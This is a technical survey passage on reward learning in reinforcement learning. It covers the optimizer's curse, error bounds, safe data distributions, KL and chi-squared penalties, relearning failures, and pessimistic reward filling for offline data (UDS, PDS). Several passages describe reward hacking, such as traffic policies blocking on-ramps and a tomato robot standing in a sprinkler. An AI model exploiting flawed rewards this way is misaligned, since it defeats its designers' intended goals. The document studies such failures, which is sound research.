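Optimisation causes overestimates even if the predictor's errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where people rank options by their estimated value. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive.

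The effect grows with the number of options. The highest of 10 such estimates averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. A policy chooses among a huge number of courses of action, so it has many chances to find a large positive error.

In this example the mistake loses no reward, because all the options are equally good. Now suppose the robot can water either a familiar plant, which it correctly expects to give a reward of 0.5, or an unfamiliar object, which truly gives 0 but whose estimated reward has a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar object, the robot wrongly chooses it 31% of the time. With ten, it chooses one of them 97.5% of the time, although no estimate is biased.

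The overestimate of the chosen option's value shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the original paper's simulated figures but confirmed this pattern. With two options and estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.56 on average if the options are equally good, and by 0.06 if one is better by 3.

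### How errors add up over time

A policy collects prediction errors at every step. Let d(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The error in its value is then

predicted value − true value = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a) · (r̂(s, a) − r(s, a))

If no prediction is wrong by more than δ, the sum is at most δ, which gives the earlier limit of δ/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an example that reaches this limit. In it, a state always leads back to itself, with a true reward of 1 and a predicted reward of 1 − δ. The error of δ recurs at every step, so the discounted total is δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ).

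The regret of the policy with the highest predicted return can be twice the largest error in any policy's predicted return, because the predictor may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one. Suppose a robot can spend all its time in one of two rooms, where the true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step, and the predictor gives 0.50 for both. Each prediction is off by only 0.01, but the robot may pick the worse room and lose 0.02 per step, a total discounted loss of 2 when γ = 0.99.

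Transition errors can do more damage than reward errors. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 changes a policy's value by at most 1. If the predicted probabilities of the next state are off by a total of 0.01 in every state, Lobel and Parr's bound on the change is about 33, out of a maximum value of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors. The robot's records limit transition errors in the unlabelled half of its room, but not in the conservatory.

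*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound with the same reward term, δ/(1 − γ), for agents that use a learned model of their environment. In that proof, δ has to cover the states that the learned model generates, so the predictor must also be accurate in those states, even if the agent never visits them.

These bounds all use the largest error in any state the policy might reach, but a test on labelled data measures the average error. Using that average to bound the error in a policy's value requires the coverage ratio C defined earlier, which compares the policy's steps with the data. If the average absolute error on the data is ε, the predicted value is wrong by at most C · ε/(1 − γ). For the policy that waters the fern, C is 100,000 and ε is 0.00002, so the bound is 200, which equals the gap between the predicted value of 100 and the true value of −100.

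### Safe data distributions

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* which labelled data would rule out such failures. They call it "error-regret mismatch" when a predictor has low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. Fluri summarised the definitions and theorems on the forum LessWrong.

Let D(s, a) be the probability of each state and action in the labelled data. The analysis uses two measures, both scaled so that they don't depend on the units of reward:

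- The predictor's expected error is the average of |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| under D, divided by range R, the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards.
- The policy's regret is the true value it loses compared with the best policy, divided by range J, the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. It runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

The data distribution D is safe for an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L if every predictor with an expected error of at most ε leads to a regret below L, whichever of its optimal policies the agent adopts.

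The definition assumes perfect optimisation. It also excludes sampling error, because ε is the predictor's expected error over the whole distribution, not its average error on a finite set of labels.

### How small the error has to be

The first theorem shows that if D gives every state and action a positive probability, then for any allowed regret L above 0, some ε > 0 makes D safe. As the expected error shrinks towards zero, the predictor has to approach the true reward everywhere, so eventually only policies with low regret are optimal under the predicted reward.

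However, the required ε can be tiny. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D · L

where min D is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. They also show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

This requirement is strict even in the most favourable case. The values of two policies can't differ by more than range R/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ) · range J / range R is at most 1. Suppose it equals 1, the rarest pair has probability 10⁻⁶ and the allowed regret is 0.1. Then ε must be below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1/√2, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸. For rewards between −1 and 1, the average absolute error would have to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

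The rarest pair matters because all of a predictor's error can fall on it. With an expected error of 7 × 10⁻⁸ and a probability of 10⁻⁶, the prediction for that pair could be wrong by 7% of the reward range if all the others were perfect. A policy that spent all its time on that pair could then look better than it is by 7% of the reward range at every step.

An ordinary test set could not confirm such a small error. A million labelled steps drawn at random from D have a 37% chance of missing the rarest pair. The simulated watering task has more than 10²¹ states, so its rarest pair has a probability below 10⁻²¹, and the same calculation gives an ε below 7 × 10⁻²³.

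### How an accurate predictor can choose a bad policy

In practice, designers can't make ε as small as they like, so Fluri and colleagues also consider a fixed ε. They prove that a data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D.

The proof constructs a bad predictor that equals the true reward except on the steps the bad policy takes, where it gives very large rewards. The highest true reward is large enough. With that choice, no prediction is wrong by more than range R, and the wrong predictions make up less than ε of the data, so the expected error is below ε. The bad policy gets the highest predicted reward at every step, so it is optimal for this predictor.

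For example, suppose ε is 1% and a policy that drowns plants uses only states and actions that make up 0.5% of the labelled data. The constructed predictor has an expected error of at most 0.5%, so it passes the test, but optimising a policy against it leads to drowning plants.

In the half-sensored room, the right half has probability zero in the labelled data. A predictor could be perfect on the left and still predict an enormous reward for drowning plants on the right. Its expected error would be zero, so no choice of ε makes this distribution safe. The same is true of the conservatory. D describes only the labelled data, so it doesn't show whether the robot has visited an unlabelled state.

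In some tasks, every data distribution is unsafe. This happens if at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and no two of them share a state-action pair. Suppose the robot starts in a hall with 100 doors, each leading to a separate room that it could flood. The 100 flooding policies have no steps in common, so their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, and at least one of them has a share of 1% or less. With ε = 1%, a predictor can be wrong about that room and still pass. Collecting labels in a different proportion only changes which room is at risk. A smaller ε would help, but with 1,000 rooms the same problem would return at ε = 0.1%.

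Fluri argues that chatbots are in a similar position, because they can phrase a harmful answer in a vast number of styles, most of them rare in the training data.

Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for optimisation without a penalty. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities, so any mixture of two safe distributions is also safe. Writing down the inequalities requires knowing the true reward function and the transitions, which limits the test to small examples.

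These worst-case results show that a bad predictor with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests and expects the same for reward learning. How often such failures cause the errors seen in practice is still unknown.

In the earlier watering experiments, the definition classes the data as unsafe both in the half-sensored room, where the predictor generalised well, and in the room with cacti, where it did not. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish predictors that will fail from those that will generalise well.

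### Staying close to a reference policy

A common precaution is to penalise the new policy for departing from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The agent then maximises

predicted value − λ · (distance from the reference policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In training with human feedback, the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only if they are equal.

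Fluri and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't remove the basic problem. If the data cover every state and action, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, then a small enough ε guarantees a result better than the reference policy. But the guarantee goes no further than that, and the required ε may again be tiny.

They also prove that a data distribution can be unsafe for penalised training. It is unsafe if some policy has the worst possible value, always chooses the same action in a given state, and takes steps that make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C is a finite constant that depends on the task, the penalty and L. The predictor has to overrate this policy by enough to outweigh the penalty. That takes larger errors than without a penalty, so the bad steps must be rarer, but such errors are still possible. For one-step tasks with a KL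 penalty, they show that data from the reference policy are unsafe if, in every state, that policy gives a low enough probability to some bad action.

The choice of distance affects what the penalty can guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied rewards that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's own steps. They compare how much time the two policies spend on each state and action, using the χ² divergence:

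χ² = Σ (d(s, a) − d_ref(s, a))² / d_ref(s, a)

If the correlation is ρ and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · (predicted improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Each improvement is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the predicted improvement is 0.8. If χ² = 1, the true improvement is at least 0.40. If χ² = 4, the lower bound falls to −0.08, so the policy may be slightly worse than the reference.

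A designer can estimate the correlation ρ from labels on a random sample of the reference policy's steps. In the half-sensored room, they can measure it only on the left, so the bound gives no guarantee for the right unless they also know the correlation there. The bound also doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes, so it can't support a first visit to the conservatory.

Penalties that compare only the actions in each state have no such guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty of this kind, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalised score but does worse than the reference policy. Small differences in actions can accumulate. In a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy because its reward emphasised the cost of insulin, and glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy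 range.

The table shows true rewards in four of their simulations, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. In the traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed, and policies raised it by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. In the pandemic task, the flawed reward left out the political damage from some decisions. In the tomato task, the robot got extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

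| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty prevented this in all four tasks. It closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Although a penalty can keep a policy away from harmful prediction errors, it can't supply the missing part of the reward.

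These results may overstate how well the penalties work, because the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires the true reward. The four tasks also use hand-written flawed rewards, so the experiments test optimisation against a wrong reward but not against the errors of a trained predictor.

A KL penalty can also fail when a few predictions are wrong by enormous amounts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² under the reference policy. If a new policy raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand, its average predicted reward rises by about 2, because errors above 1,000 average 2,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.006.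 If the policy instead raises the chance of an error above a million to one in a million, it gets the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. A policy can therefore get a high predicted reward and stay close to the reference without earning any more true reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true reward if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. They tested language-model predictors, which looked light-tailed, but they expect that real errors are not independent of the true reward. Limiting predictions to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it wouldn't help with the plastic fern, whose predicted reward of +1 is well within the normal range.

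### Predictors that fail to train a second policy

Researchers often train a predictor and a policy together, collecting new labels on the policy's behaviour as it changes. The policy can end up performing well even if the predictor hasn't learned the task. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the predictor by freezing it, training a new policy from scratch on its predictions and scoring that policy with the true reward. They call a poor result a relearning failure.

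Their first test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forwards and penalised for large movements. The predictor learned from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers used the true reward to answer each comparison. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the first policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they trained ten predictors and then five new policies on each predictor.

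With more training, the first policy earned more true reward, but the new policies earned less. The setting that looked best by the usual measure, the first policy's true reward, therefore produced the worst predictors for training a new policy.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this is due to the labelled data. With 8 million steps, the first policy soon ran well, so most of the compared clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, average and good behaviour more evenly. A predictor trained mostly on good running has few labels for the random movements a new policy starts with, or for the stages between falling over and running, so it may give that policy little useful guidance early on. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis directly by balancing the clips.

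The second test used a 20-by-20 grid, divided into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earned reward for staying inside. Each predictor learned from 2,500 comparisons, and the experiment used 20 random seeds. The first policies usually stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outside.

With a single predictor per run, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. Some predictors had wrongly given cells outside higher rewards than any cell inside, so policies that did well according to the predictions could still fail. The researchers calculated each new policy directly from the predicted rewards instead of training it step by step, so a lack of guidance early in training can't explain these failures, although it might in HalfCheetah.

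When the researchers averaged the outputs of five predictors, every new policy did at least as well as the first policy from the same run. The first policies' performance hardly changed, so measuring only that would have missed the benefit. These results fit the selection effect, because if five predictors make independent errors of equal size, averaging them divides the standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. Among 200 cells with normally distributed errors, the largest error would then average 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single predictor's error, instead of 2.7 times. Averaging wouldn't remove errors that all five predictors shared.

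Longer training didn't cause relearning failures in every environment. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner, training beyond about 400,000 steps moved the predictor further from the true reward, but the new policies still performed well. The task was so simple that these errors didn't change which route looked best. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and reward functions were simple, so the measures that helped there might not help in larger tasks.

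Later tests gave mixed results. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that new policies for a simulated walking robot usually did slightly worse than the policies trained alongside the predictors. For a four-legged robot, some new policies did better.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from flawed, hand-written rewards and learned corrections from comparisons between policies. They trained new policies on the corrected rewards in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, with three random seeds each. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in all three tasks. With much longer training, performance improved in the pandemic task but got worse in the glucose task, which suggests that a reward function may be reliable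 only up to a certain amount of optimisation. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair.

Relearning failures matter most when nobody can add labels during training. In offline reinforcement learning, every policy trained on a fixed predictor is in the same position as McKinney and colleagues' new policies. An algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions has some protection. This is consistent with the earlier robot-arm experiments, where D4PG, which has no such constraint, failed.

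## Cautious reward estimates for unlabelled data

Offline datasets typically have a few labelled steps and many unlabelled ones, and nobody can correct an overestimated reward while the policy trains. One remedy is to fill in the missing rewards with deliberately low estimates, which are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Caution about rewards and about actions

Filling in low rewards protects an agent only on the steps in its records, such as those from the unlabelled half of the watering robot's room, and not on actions the robot never tried or places it never visited. Offline algorithms need separate precautions for those, and most of the experiments below use one of two algorithms that include them.

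Conservative Q-learning (CQL) fits the Bellman equation as usual but adds a penalty:

β · (average Q-value of sampled actions − average Q-value of recorded actions)

The sampled actions come from the whole range of possible actions. Minimising the penalty therefore lowers the values of actions missing from the data and raises the values of recorded ones. The policy still picks the action with the highest value, so it can choose an unrecorded action if the estimated gain is large enough.

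Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. For each state it learns a value V(s) close to that of the best recorded actions, then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, an action whose value is 0.5 above V gets a weight of 4.5, and one 0.5 below V gets 0.22. Copying keeps the policy close to the data even when a reward is wrong, as in the robot-arm experiments of Konyushkova and colleagues.

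### Giving every unlabelled step the lowest reward

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest cautious estimate. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), keeps the true rewards on labelled steps, gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, and trains CQL on the combined data. They shift the rewards so that the lowest is 0.

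In the AntMaze test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The labelled data were ten demonstrations, and the unlabelled data were a million steps of walking to other places. The robot scored 17.2 when trained on the demonstrations alone, 82.7 with UDS, and 83.1 with the true reward for every step.

A step with a reward of zero can still have a high value, because the Bellman equation adds the value of the next state. The robot could therefore learn how to get around the maze from the unlabelled steps, and where the goal was from the demonstrations.

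UDS reduces sampling error but introduces reward bias. Suppose the data contain 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled records of the same action in the same state, and the action's true reward is 1. UDS treats the unlabelled rewards as 0, so the average recorded reward is 0.1, and the reward bias is the difference between this average and the true reward. However, the agent has ten times as many records of where the action leads as it would from the labelled data alone, which reduces the sampling error in its estimates.

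If the same share of transitions is labelled for every state and action, the best policy stays the same, as it does when labels are missing at random. Otherwise, the length of the task matters. Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which the reward bias term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) and the sampling error term in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bias term by 10 and the sampling error term by 100, so longer tasks justify accepting more reward bias in exchange for extra transitions.

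### Why underestimates do less harm

Suppose the transitions are known and no filled-in reward is higher than the true one. Let V(π) be a policy's true value and V̂(π) its value under the filled-in rewards. The chosen policy π̂ has the highest V̂, so compared with the truly best policy π\*,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π\*)

The regret, V(π\*) − V(π̂), is therefore at most V(π\*) − V̂(π\*). This bound depends only on how much the filled-in rewards underestimate the true rewards on the best policy's steps. If the best policy spends 10% of its discounted time on steps whose rewards are underestimated by 0.5, the regret is at most 0.05/(1 − γ), or 5 with γ = 0.99.

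Overestimates violate the first inequality, and a single one can lead the policy to the wrong state from anywhere. For example, suppose the watering robot can water a familiar plant for a reward of 0.5 or choose among 1,000 unfamiliar objects whose true reward is 0. If it underestimates all 1,000 objects, it still waters the plant and loses nothing, but if it overestimates even one by 1, it chooses that object and gets 0.5 less reward each time.

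Underestimates can also reduce the robot's reward. If one of the objects truly gives 1 but its estimate is 0, the robot keeps watering the familiar plant and again loses 0.5.

### When the lowest reward fails

Yu and colleagues mixed data from random, half-trained ("medium") and fully trained ("expert") policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forwards without falling. Each mixture had 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour.

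| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | UDS | Reweighted UDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

UDS did worse than discarding the unlabelled data in two of these mixtures, for different reasons. When the labelled data were medium and the unlabelled data random, using the true rewards would have helped, so the zero rewards caused the drop. When expert data were combined with medium data, using the true rewards lowered the score as much as using zeros did, so the zeros can't explain the drop.

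UDS also needs enough unlabelled data to compensate for the bias. With random labelled data and only 10,000 expert steps, it scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 with the true rewards. In a robot-arm door-opening task, 152,000 labelled steps already covered the states well, and adding other tasks' data with zero rewards cut the success rate from 14.8% to 0%.

The reweighted version gives more influence to unlabelled steps that seem useful. In theory, the bias is smallest if the share of each state and action in the data is proportional to the square root of two quantities multiplied together: its share in the labelled data and its share in the learned policy's behaviour. These shares are hard to estimate from a fixed dataset, so Yu and colleagues use the estimated values instead:

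weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, a) − q)/τ))

In the Hopper and AntMaze tests, q is the median Q-value of the labelled steps, and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. An unlabelled step with a Q-value of q gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a Q-value 2τ lower gets 0.12. Reweighting improved the score in all five mixtures above but didn't help with only 10,000 expert steps, where the score was 10.1.

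### Subtracting the uncertainty

UDS ignores what the labels show about similar steps. Hu and colleagues use this information in Provable Data Sharing (PDS), which subtracts the confidence width from the predicted reward:

r̃ = max(φᵀθ̂ − α · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0)

In the earlier example with 100 labels of 1 at (1, 0), the prediction at that point was 0.99 and its maximum error was 0.47, so PDS fills in 0.52. At (0.6, 0.8), the prediction was 0.59 but the maximum error was about 3.8, so PDS fills in 0. With 10,000 labels at (1, 0), PDS would fill in about 0.94 at that point and still fill in 0 at (0.6, 0.8).

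For neural networks, the method replaces the width with the disagreement among an ensemble:

r̃ = max(μ − kσ, 0)

Here μ is the average prediction for a step, σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and k sets the amount of caution. With k = 0, the method is ordinary reward prediction. As k grows without limit, the method becomes UDS wherever the networks disagree at all. For rewards between 0 and 1, a step with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.8 with k = 0, 0.5 with k = 3 and 0 with k = 8 or more. Like k-of-N optimisation, the method can't detect errors that all the networks share.

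In their experiments, Hu and colleagues start from the lowest of ten predictions instead of the average, which is usually about 1.5 standard deviations lower. They then subtract kσ, where

k = 25 · max(mean labelled reward − mean unlabelled reward, 0) / |mean labelled reward|

Both means are predictions. If the mean reward is 0.8 for the labelled data and 0.6 for the unlabelled data, k is 6.25. If the unlabelled mean is at least as high as the labelled mean, k is 0, and the estimate is cautious only because it uses the lowest prediction.

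A weakness of this rule is that it becomes less cautious when the predictor overestimates the unlabelled rewards. For example, if the predictor mistakes cacti for thirsty plants, their high predicted rewards raise the unlabelled mean, which reduces k.

### What labels and unlabelled steps each contribute

For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Hu and colleagues prove a regret bound with two terms. With high probability, the regret is at most

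A/(1 − γ)² · √(d³ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + B/(1 − γ) · √(d² / (N₀C₀))

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each dataset covers the best policy. Larger values mean better coverage, unlike with the ratio C used earlier. A and B contain constants and logarithmic factors.

As in the bound of Zhang and colleagues, labelled and unlabelled data both reduce the first term, which comes from transitions, but only labelled data reduce the second, which comes from rewards. If the labelled data miss a feature that the best policy depends on, C₀ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

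For comparison, the average error in the rewards that UDS uses is N₁/(N₀ + N₁) times the average size of the unlabelled rewards. With twice as many unlabelled steps as labelled ones, that is two thirds of their average size. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this error, although the error does no harm if it scales all the rewards equally.

Real tasks are rarely linear. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends the method to kernels, which measure similarity between steps and allow curved reward functions. Its bound again has one term for the labelled data and one for the unlabelled data. However, it requires data that cover every policy under consideration, whereas Hu and colleagues need coverage of only the best policy.

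### Caution about rewards alone

If the unlabelled data are plentiful and varied, an agent may not need to be cautious about transitions as well. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, combine low reward estimates with ordinary algorithms that have no further pessimism. Their guarantee requires a condition they call semi-coverage, which has two parts:

- The labelled data cover every state and action that the best policy uses.
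- The labelled and unlabelled data together cover every state and action that any policy might use.

The labelled data need to cover only the best policy because, by the earlier inequality, only underestimates along that policy's steps can cause regret if the estimates are never too high. An ordinary predictor can overestimate the reward for any step, so its labels would have to cover every policy. The second part of the condition replaces pessimism about transitions. It holds if the watering robot has tried everything in both halves of its room, but fails if the robot can also enter a conservatory missing from the data.

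Zhu and colleagues use unlabelled steps to make the reward estimate more precise, in four stages:

1. Train a flexible model, such as a random forest, on the labelled rewards.
2. Fit a simpler regression to the forest's errors on the labelled steps.
3. Fit the same kind of regression to the forest's predictions on the unlabelled steps.
4. Add the two regressions, then subtract a multiple of the standard error.

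If the forest predicts well, its errors vary less than the rewards, so stage 2 has less to estimate from the scarce labels. This gain depends on the forest being accurate, so it is consistent with the earlier result that unlabelled steps leave the confidence width unchanged. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the remaining uncertainty shrinks only as the number of labels grows. The method assumes that the forest's predictions follow the same pattern in both datasets.

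The work was motivated by deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implant sends electrical pulses into the brain. The device records brain signals every second, but a score for how slowly the patient moves is available only every two minutes. Zhu and colleagues fitted a simulator to data from one patient and generated 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations under random stimulation. The table shows the average total reward over 200 repetitions, where values closer to zero are better.

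| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Labelled data only | −1198 |
| Labelled data only, cautious rewards | −1179 |
| Ordinary reward prediction | −1166 |
| UDS | −1205 |
| PDS | −1142 |
| Semi-pessimistic method | −1124 |

UDS did worse than discarding the unlabelled data, and cautious prediction did better than ordinary prediction. The standard errors were at most 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. But the training data and the evaluation both came from the simulator, so the results don't show how the policies would affect a patient.

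The random stimulation also suited the semi-pessimistic method, because it covered both possible actions widely. In a separate simulation, Zhu and colleagues compared the semi-pessimistic method with a version that is also cautious about transitions. The fully cautious version did better when the unlabelled data came from a policy close to the best one, and worse when they came from nearly random behaviour.

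### Two papers with opposite results

Yu and colleagues found that UDS usually beat reward prediction, while Hu and colleagues often found the reverse. The table shows the main conflicts. Its Meta-World results can only be compared within a row, because Yu and colleagues report success rates and Hu and colleagues use a score that reaches 182 on the easiest task.

| Task | Source and algorithm | Prediction | UDS | PDS | True rewards |
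|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze | Yu and colleagues, CQL | 0.0 | 82.7 | – | 83.1 |
| Meta-World average | Yu and colleagues, CQL | 41.0% | 56.4% | – | 59.4% |
| Meta-World average | Hu and colleagues, IQL | 105.5 | 57.2 | 119.1 | 113.0 |
| Hopper, random labelled and expert unlabelled | Yu and colleagues, CQL | – | 95.9 | – | 102.8 |
| Hopper, random labelled and expert unlabelled | Hu and colleagues, IQL | 84.7 | 4.3 | 92.3 | 40.1 |

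AntMaze suits UDS because nearly all the zero rewards UDS assigns there are correct. When Yu and colleagues split the medium-maze data into three tasks with different goals, only 4.3% of the data shared between tasks reached the relevant goal. A reward predictor therefore has little room to improve on UDS, and it can do worse if it gives positive rewards far from the goal.

However, prediction did not do poorly in every implementation. On medium-maze data divided at random among three goals, it scored 3.8 in Yu and colleagues' tests but 27.2 in Hu and colleagues'. UDS varied less, scoring 26.5 and 19.6 respectively.

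Both papers used the tasks of opening and closing a door and a drawer from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. In both, prediction did much better than UDS at closing the door. It succeeded 99.3% of the time in Yu and colleagues' tests, compared with 12.3% for UDS, and scored 110.8 in Hu and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.0 for UDS. The door starts closed in the other tasks, so 99.2% of their data count as successes at closing it, but UDS marks all of them as failures.

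The two papers report opposite rankings for the drawer-opening task. In the first, prediction succeeded 13.3% of the time and UDS 61.8%. In the second, by Hu and colleagues, prediction scored 102.6 and UDS 30.4. Only 0.1% of the shared data solve this task, so UDS uses almost the same rewards as an agent that has the true ones. Yet the agent with the true rewards scored 135.6 in Hu and colleagues' tests, far more than UDS.

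Such similar rewards are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 100 points. The UDS score had a standard deviation of 60.4 over five runs, which is about what would result if one run scored 152 and the other four scored zero. Unstable training may therefore explain much of the gap.

### The Hopper results

In the Hopper experiments, Yu and colleagues used 10,000 labelled random steps and a million unlabelled expert steps, while Hu and colleagues used 50,000 and 100,000 respectively. The smaller expert dataset alone doesn't explain the collapse of UDS, because UDS still scored 81.8 when Yu and colleagues used 100,000 expert steps.

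The ratio of unlabelled expert steps to labelled random steps may matter more. Yu and colleagues' scores fell from 97.0 at a ratio of 100 to 81.8 at a ratio of ten and 10.0 at a ratio of one. Hu and colleagues' ratio was only two, so a very low score is consistent with this pattern. UDS gives all the expert steps a reward of zero but keeps the mostly positive rewards of the random steps, which makes the random behaviour look better.

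The choice of algorithm may also contribute. IQL copies recorded actions according to their estimated values, so it could learn to copy the random actions at the start of an episode and fall over before reaching the states in the expert data. Neither paper tested both algorithms on the same mixture, so the separate effects of algorithm and data are unknown.

Stranger still, agents trained with PDS scored 92.3 and those with ordinary prediction 84.7, while those given the true rewards scored only 40.1. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the scores were 101.4, 95.3 and 15.8, in the same order. More accurate rewards can't explain these results, because no prediction is more accurate than the true rewards. With CQL, agents given the true rewards scored 96.3 on 10,000 random and 100,000 expert steps, so the score of 40.1 probably reflects how IQL learned from this mixture.

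The advantage of PDS over ordinary prediction is also small here. When Hu and colleagues used larger networks for the predictor, ordinary prediction rose to 92.3 as well. Pessimism helped more when the labelled data was expert and the unlabelled data was random. On Walker2d, an average of ten predictors scored 18.9 and PDS scored 77.6, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. But PDS scored only 39.5 on the same mixture in the paper's main comparison, so even one method's results vary considerably.

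The number of labels matters too. In Yu and colleagues' tests with labelled expert data and unlabelled medium data, doubling the labelled steps from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the score for reward prediction from 51.7 to 96.7 and the score for UDS from 64.4 to 99.2. Testing only the smaller dataset would have made prediction look much less useful.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

An agent can do well on some of these benchmarks without being trained on the true rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five offline algorithms, including CQL and IQL, on three kinds of wrong rewards: zero on every step, random numbers, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, some of the algorithms still learned good policies, occasionally better than those trained on the true rewards.

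A small grid shows how this happens. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A record ends as soon as the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to anything that isn't in the data, including whatever would follow the end of a short record. It therefore favours actions that keep the agent within the data for a long time, and these lead to the key. The pessimistic agent reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while an agent that imitated the data failed.

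Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward without leaving the states and actions in the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the rewards hardly matter. This can happen when the data come from experts, or when bad behaviour ends an episode early, as falling does in Hopper.

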